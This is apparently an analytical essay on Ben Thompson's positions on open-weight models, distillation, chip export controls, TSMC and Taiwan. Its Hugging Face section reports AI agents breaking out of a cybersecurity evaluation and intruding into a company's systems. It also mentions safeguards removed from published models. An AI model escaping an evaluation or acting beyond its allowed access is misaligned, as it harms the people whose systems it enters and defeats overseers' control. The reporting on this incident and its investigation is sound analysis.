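Washington was moving in the opposite direction from Thompson. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quoted the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, calling Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Even the defenders of open models asked for less than Thompson did. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 24, companies including Meta and Microsoft defended distillation as a normal technique but accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern.

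Anthropic's main objection is about China, and limiting the law to American companies would not fully address it. If an American company distilled Claude and published the resulting model, a Chinese lab could download it the same day. Thompson would presumably reply that Chinese labs already query Claude directly.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Thompson thinks people were overreacting to Chinese models, except on cybersecurity. In July an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, and carried out "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune (2026). The company's security team first tried to investigate with a leading American model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, on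 its own machines to analyze more than 17,000 log entries, The Stack reported.

Thompson thought this showed that American policy had made American companies dependent on China for their defense. He asked the government to loosen restrictions on using Fable and Sol for security work, and to put American makers of open models on an equal footing with Chinese ones. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted his conclusion with approval in *Words of wisdom on Chinese AI and our responses* (2026).

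Hugging Face drew a more limited lesson. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommends that defenders have a capable model ready to run on their own infrastructure, partly so that safeguards don't lock them out. Labs could fix that problem without releasing any weights by giving verified defenders fuller access. The other reason is to keep the attacker's data and any stolen credentials inside the company, which requires a model the company can run itself. Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

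The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's own agents, which had broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation. METR and Redwood Research later investigated the agents' behavior, and Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The best-known AI attack of the summer therefore came from inside a closed lab. This weakens any claim that keeping weights private is enough to keep a model under control, although it does not make published weights any safer.

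Thompson qualified this argument in August. Attack and defense take the same skill, he wrote, but mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker loses nothing when an automated attempt fails, while a failed automated repair may break a working system or open a new security hole, so companies keep a person in the loop and respond more slowly. He expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, because they have the full code of their own software and attackers have to probe it from outside. Until companies trust AI to make repairs by itself, though, they will be at a disadvantage even if they have the same models as attackers.

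### Releases that nobody can recall

The main objection to open weights is that a release is permanent. A lab that discovers people misusing a closed model can block them or tighten its safeguards. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the lab cannot take the copies back. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers label them "guardrail-free", with 22 million downloads in 30 days, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. The signatories of the open letter conceded that a developer loses control of weights after release.

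Anthropic declined to sign, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it as the only frontier lab to do so. In an explanation Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American labs from competition but do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for stricter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

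This differs considerably from the position Thompson attributes to the frontier labs, which he says will "kick and scream" about open competition. A testing rule could still amount to a ban if no open model could pass it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) found Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but warned that restricting access might favor large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

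Thompson answers the safety objection by arguing that models capable of serious attacks are already widely available, so the only viable defense is to give defenders the best models too. Amodei doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. Thompson's reply does not work there, because protecting a population takes far longer than patching software, which a company with a good enough model can do overnight. His case for openness is about software, and he has not shown that it extends to biology.

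The danger a new release adds depends on what people can already download. According to the argument from a minimum, a lab adds little risk when it publishes a model weaker than one already open. A lab whose model is stronger than every other open model cannot use that defense, because its release raises the minimum capability available to everyone.

The gap between the best closed and open models also gives defenders a head start, but only if the labs and the government let them use the closed ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, estimates the gap at about six months and writes that it has held for several years. He adds that a lead of that length would limit the threat of open models escaping human control if the closed labs learn to align their own. A shorter lead would presumably limit it less, and Amodei warns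 in his statement for Anthropic that distillation can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier. Thompson's proposal to permit distillation would probably shorten the lead further, giving defenders a smaller head start.

A ban on Chinese models would end the dependence on China that worries Thompson, and Amodei mentions in his statement reports that some American officials were considering one for American companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although Axios pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models yet. A ban would also have taken away the model that Hugging Face's team fell back on. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem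 for research. Thompson's point about costs will not draw companies away from Chinese models for now, because they pay the current price even if Sol would be cheaper with enough chips.

Thompson would rather have American alternatives to Chinese open models, and Amazon presented an open-weight model called Ergo at its annual cloud computing event. In his summary of December 2, Thompson called the event strikingly coherent and wrote that "even better, it came with a new open weights model". Amazon has a reason to give a model away because it rents out computing power, and people who download the model need somewhere to run it. Thompson had named Amazon as a likely winner from open models in January 2025 for the same reason. So at least one large American company had enough reason to publish an open model without any change to the law on distillation. But Thompson complained in July that American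 open models were worse than Chinese ones, and releasing one more does not by itself resolve that complaint.

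## Why does he doubt the controls on chips for China?

Thompson wants China to depend more on Taiwanese chips. China claims Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and has never ruled out taking the island by force. Thompson believes that China has a reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs TSMC, and that American restrictions are weakening that reason.

### The deterrence argument

He brought most of the argument together in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025), quoting passages he had written years earlier. These are its steps, with the date of each:

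1. A war over Taiwan would probably damage TSMC's factories, and both China and the United States need what they make. Both therefore have a reason to avoid one (2020).
2. If the United States cuts China off from TSMC, China has less to lose from such a war (2020, after President Trump barred the Chinese technology company Huawei from using TSMC).
3. Restrictions also spur China to build its own chip industry, which further reduces its need for TSMC (2018, after American action against the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE).
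4. As China makes more of the older, simpler chips, it gains a reason to attack TSMC, because the United States makes few of them and would struggle without Taiwan's (October 2022).
5. Meanwhile, the American AI industry has come to depend completely on TSMC (February 2025).
6. If only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to disable TSMC (January and March 2026).

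The point about older chips comes from Stratechery's *Chips and China*, published three weeks after the first controls. TSMC keeps its factories running for decades. One built in 1990 still operates, and nearly all of its revenue is profit because TSMC paid for it long ago. Intel sold or reused its old equipment whenever it moved to a new generation, so the United States has little capacity to make older chips. In 2019 it made 9 percent of the world's chips with features larger than 45 nanometers, while China made 23 percent. Thompson guessed that China's share had since passed 35 percent. He thought the United States would find basic chips harder to replace than advanced ones, because Intel was only three to five years behind TSMC in advanced chips.

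He was less alarmed in 2022 than he later became. He expected the controls to hold back Chinese AI in the medium term, but to increase the danger to Taiwan immediately and eventually create a Chinese competitor. On balance, he doubted that war would come, because it would ruin both economies.

Thompson outlined the last step in February 2025, when he wrote that an American lead in military AI would make it prudent for China to move sooner. He made the argument more specific in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (January 2026). Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson replied that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories that Chinese missiles could easily destroy without an invasion. In March he faulted Amodei for saying little about Taiwan except that a conflict there would slow the adoption of AI, according to TBPN Digest's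 *Ben Thompson if AI is like nuclear weapons private companies cant expect* (2026).

### Two readings of DeepSeek

At first, Thompson did not call for an end to the controls. *SMIC*, his index of pieces on China's leading foundry, includes an October 2023 article on how the ban could succeed. In January 2025 he still thought the motive for the diffusion rule made sense. DeepSeek's success that month gave him a reason to reconsider.

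DeepSeek had trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s, which compute as fast as Nvidia's H100 but have slower connections between chips. Those connections matter because training splits the work among many chips, which must constantly share their results. In his January 27 *DeepSeek FAQ* on Stratechery, Thompson pointed out that the engineers had programmed 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage this traffic. Nvidia's standard programming platform, CUDA, does not allow that, so they had to write in a much lower-level language.

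Thompson argued that this design makes sense only for a company limited to H800s. With H100s, he thought, DeepSeek would probably have used more chips and optimized less. He concluded that DeepSeek had probably trained the model on legal chips, and that the controls seemed to have led directly to its innovations. Those innovations would also help Chinese companies get more from Huawei's Ascend chips. He granted that DeepSeek would do even better with more computing power, but he disliked a policy of denying old technology to a rival instead of competing to invent the next one.

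Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published the same month, treated V3 as an ordinary point on a trend. Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year. V3 was also weaker than the leading American models of the year before, and a model that much weaker would cost about half as much to train. Together, these factors would put V3's cost at about an eighth of theirs. He thought DeepSeek had done no better than that, though it was new for a Chinese company to get there first.

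He denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. The company reportedly had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, so it did not have much less computing power than American labs. He also didn't think the controls had failed, because he thought they were not designed to stop tens of thousands of chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and building it would take millions of chips. A buyer can hide $1 billion of purchases but not easily $100 billion. If China could not get millions of chips, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead.

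The 20 processing units are good evidence that slow connections shaped DeepSeek's software, but poor evidence about what other chips the company owned. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. If so, it had access to nearly five times as many H100s as the total number of chips it used for V3, which casts some doubt on Thompson's guess about what it would have done with them. But DeepSeek may have needed the H100s for other work, or received them too late to use for V3.

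Even if the controls produced DeepSeek's innovations, American labs can use those innovations too, because DeepSeek published its methods. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* points out that a technique that lets a small company match today's models also lets a company with a larger cluster build a stronger one. The controls could therefore have made DeepSeek more inventive and still preserved the American lead.

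### What he would do instead

A month after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Thompson proposed a trade that would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let them, including Huawei, order their own designs from TSMC. Huawei would still use SMIC, but less and with less urgency. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek would stay on Nvidia's software instead of helping to build a Chinese alternative. He admitted that this would "unleash China in terms of AI", which the controls were meant to prevent.

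At the same time, Thompson wanted to tighten the ban on chipmaking equipment by closing its generous loopholes, so that China's foundries would fall behind and its companies would need TSMC. SMIC relies almost entirely on Western machines for its most advanced process, and the loopholes had let it keep buying them.

This is in tension with his 2018 warning, because if a ban on chips drives China to make chips, a ban on chipmaking machines should drive it to make the machines. Thompson accepted that risk, and his earlier work suggests why he might think it smaller than the risk from banning chips. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, have more than 100,000 parts and come from one Dutch company, ASML. To copy ASML, China would also have to copy its suppliers, including the German makers of its mirrors and lasers.

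The rest of the plan would reduce American dependence on Taiwan. The government would subsidize factories for older chips, which no company has a commercial reason to build in the United States while TSMC exists. For advanced chips, it would turn Intel into a real alternative to TSMC:

- Broadcom or Qualcomm would take over Intel's processor business at a nominal price and guarantee orders for Intel's factories.
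- The government would subsidize Nvidia chips made by Intel. If Nvidia refused, it would buy Intel's own AI chips in bulk and offer them free to developers of open-source models.
- Chip startups would get heavy subsidies to manufacture at Intel if they made their basic designs open source.
- Developers who trained models on American-made chips would get protection from copyright claims if they released their training data.

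This is a lot of government intervention for a writer who distrusts regulation. Thompson said that some of the ideas, taken alone, went against his principles or were "even downright dangerous". Within days he conceded that ending the chip ban "might be a mistake", and said he hoped people who wanted more controls would see that they could be wrong too. The concession appears in *Tough Decisions and Tradeoffs*, a Stratechery digest by Rangoola.

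He kept the proposal anyway. In January 2026 he welcomed the Trump administration's move to allow sales of the H200, and repeated that Chinese companies should have access to TSMC but not to chipmaking equipment. He may have narrowed the proposal by March. In 2025 he had wanted to sell China the best chips, but TBPN Digest reports his position as letting China buy chips a generation or two behind the best.

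### The shortage TSMC creates without a war

Most of *TSMC Risk* concerns a danger unrelated to China. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had told investors they could not get enough computing power to meet demand. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said his customers had told him the bottleneck was TSMC's chips, not electricity.

Thompson traced the shortage to TSMC's investment, which jumped in 2021 but fell slightly in 2023 and 2024, while the launch of ChatGPT set off a rush to build data centers. Investment rose 37 percent in 2025, to $41 billion, and TSMC planned to spend between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026. But a new factory takes two to three years to build, so Wei expected the 2026 spending to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027.

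TSMC has good reason to be careful. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are for building and equipping factories, and it cannot recover them if demand disappears. Wei said that a mistake would be "a big disaster". But if TSMC builds too little, its customers lose sales, possibly worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Thompson argues that TSMC has passed the risk of guessing wrong about AI to the cloud companies, which have less reason to notice it because lost sales do not appear in their accounts.

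Thompson argues that begging TSMC to build more will not help, because customers would only be asking it to take the risk back. TSMC would invest more if it feared losing customers to Samsung or Intel, and their new factories would also add supply. But no customer wants to go first, because moving a chip to another foundry takes years and the result may be worse. Thompson hopes the cost of the shortage will overcome this reluctance. He thinks this is also how the industry will come to rely less on Taiwan, if it ever does, because companies rarely pay to insure against a war that may not happen but can already see the sales they are losing.

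The shortage also counts against his China proposal. While TSMC cannot fill its orders, any capacity it gives Huawei is unavailable to American companies. Unlike the H200 rule, his plan has no safeguard against delays for American customers, although he described China's renewed dependence as an acceptable tradeoff until American factories were ready.

### How much China can make for itself

Supporters of the controls have strong evidence that China is far behind. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, recorded in 2025, the former National Security Council official Chris McGuire multiplied the number of chips each country makes by their quality. Huawei's best chip was roughly equal on paper to Nvidia's H100 of 2022. He calculated from the companies' published plans that Nvidia's best chip in 2027 would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei would need to make about 200 million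 chips that year to match Nvidia's total, which he thought impossible.

McGuire used a press report that Huawei would make 600,000 AI chips in 2026, which now looks too low. Somala and Bye (2026) put the figure at 1.5 million in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI. But they estimated that Nvidia would make about 6 million chips, each roughly seven times as powerful as Huawei's, so Huawei's total computing power would be about 25 times smaller. They expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

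Satellite images support this picture. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses the rooftop cooling equipment at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power its computers could draw, and from that how many chips it held. The estimate is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It is uncertain, but even the top of the range, 141,000, would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Thompson had suggested in 2025 that China could partly make up for weaker chips by building more data centers with more power. China has the electricity, which *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes as a way to narrow the gap, but it lacks the chips to use it. Huawei has even shelved plans to sell AI chips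 abroad because it cannot meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

Thompson also expected Chinese companies to write the software that would make Huawei's chips a serious option, particularly for inference. DeepSeek has since added support for them, which SemiAnalysis covered in an October 2026 report, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. The German site Hardwareluxx reports that DeepSeek also plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei chips (Gerke, *Huawei Ascend 950DT*). China therefore has a substitute for Nvidia's chips, but its supply falls far short of what it needs.

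China makes up part of the difference by renting computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote use of foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site. It forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but that forecast came before the American government issued its rule on renting. So China still relied heavily on foreign chips four years after the controls began, and most of these presumably came from TSMC. By Thompson's logic, the new rule is a mistake because it would reduce China's remaining dependence on those chips.

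None of this evidence refutes the deterrence argument, because a country that needs TSMC's best chips but cannot buy them loses little if the factories are destroyed. If McGuire is right that the gap is large and growing, the controls are working as intended, and Thompson thinks that is when China would be most tempted to attack. To answer him, a supporter of the controls has to show that chips have little influence on what China does about Taiwan.

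### Do China's aims in Taiwan depend on chips?

China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, founded in 1987, so chips cannot explain why China wants the island. At most they affect when it might act and what it would lose. Thompson does not claim otherwise, and in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* he lists several other things that have kept the peace, including military strength, trade and credible threats to fight. He thinks the military balance has shifted decisively toward China. He never estimates how much of the remaining deterrence comes from TSMC, and without an estimate it is hard to say whether restoring that part would be worth giving China better AI.

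His own writing gives a reason to think the effect is modest. In 2022 he doubted there would be a war, mainly because the American and Chinese economies were so intertwined, and the controls affect only a small part of that trade. China can also still buy many less advanced chips from TSMC, so it would lose something if the factories closed.

An attack on TSMC would also be a poor way for China to end an American lead in AI. It would stop the supply of new chips, but the United States would keep the millions already in its data centers, and China would risk war with a country that had better AI. An attack makes more sense if China acts early, before the lead is decisive, and its leaders believe a few more years of chips would make it permanent. Amodei has said publicly that such a lasting lead is possible and desirable. Chinese leaders who believed him would have some reason to fear waiting,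 which is the most persuasive part of Thompson's case.

But selling chips does not obviously remove the danger. Amodei argues that if both countries had powerful AI, China could devote more of its talent and money to military uses and take the lead. A stronger China might be less afraid of falling behind and more confident of winning a war over Taiwan. Thompson's trade also depends on China agreeing to rely again on a supplier that Washington has already cut off once. The H200 is not an encouraging precedent, since Nvidia still expected no revenue from data center computing chips in China ten months after the United States relaxed its rule.

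Thompson's solution to American dependence on TSMC has a similar complication. If Intel and Samsung could replace TSMC, China would gain less by destroying it, but the United States would also have less reason to defend Taiwan. Thompson acknowledges that Taiwan sees TSMC as leverage to secure American protection. When TSMC announced more American factories in 2025 without giving dates or specifying manufacturing processes, he assumed that Taiwan was keeping this leverage, its "Silicon Shield", according to a summary in Stratechery's *Trade*.

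### Huang's case and Huang's fall

Thompson and Huang both wanted Nvidia to sell to China, but for different reasons. Huang explained his in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025). A computing platform improves as more developers use it, and he said half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. He argued that if Nvidia stayed out of China, those developers would build a rival platform, which China would then export. He valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year.

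Thompson told Huang that he agreed, and called it "precisely backwards" to limit China's access to chips while selling it the machines to make them. But Thompson's argument, unlike Huang's, depends on TSMC's factories being in Taiwan. Thompson's plan would also hurt Nvidia in some ways, by letting Huawei use TSMC and by pressing Nvidia to move production to Intel.

Huang's version is the weaker of the two. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Nvidia's chips were far better and that China could already make all the chips it needed. If the second claim is true, China has little reason to depend on Nvidia, but if it is false, selling to China gives it computing power it could not otherwise have. In 2025 he had also said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which McGuire called patently false. McGuire said that once the government allows only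 chips slightly better than China's, American companies profit by exaggerating how good China's are.

Thompson has since undermined the part of his case that he shared with Huang. In *Obituaries* (November 16, 2026), he argues that CUDA protects Nvidia much less than it used to. Most developers now build on a language model and never work with the chip directly, Anthropic has learned to run its models on Amazon's and Google's chips, and AI can write the software that once tied customers to Nvidia. If he is right, keeping Chinese developers on CUDA is worth less than he thought in 2025, and his proposal depends almost entirely on his argument about Taiwan.

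Thompson wrote the essay after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12. He believes the underlying cause was political, because Washington had come to treat Nvidia as a defense contractor while Huang kept running it as an ordinary company. His example is Nvidia's immediate response to the first controls, the A800, which was an A100 with a third of its connections disabled. He writes that Nvidia did "the bare minimum" to obey the letter of the rules and never followed their spirit.

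He suspects that Nvidia was equally lax about Singaporean companies that allegedly acted as fronts for Chinese buyers. Some of that business was legal renting, but in other cases the chips themselves allegedly ended up in China.

Thompson had been more sympathetic in May 2025, when he reminded Huang that Nvidia had basically designed the H20 to the previous administration's specifications before the new one restricted it. In both accounts, Nvidia seems to have read the published limits and built the best chip they allowed. A government that wants more can change the limits, as this one repeatedly did. Thompson's explanation of Huang's resignation is an inference about how Washington uses power, much like his prediction in March that the state would not tolerate Anthropic's independence. A week after Huang resigned, the government's rule on renting chips abroad took effect.
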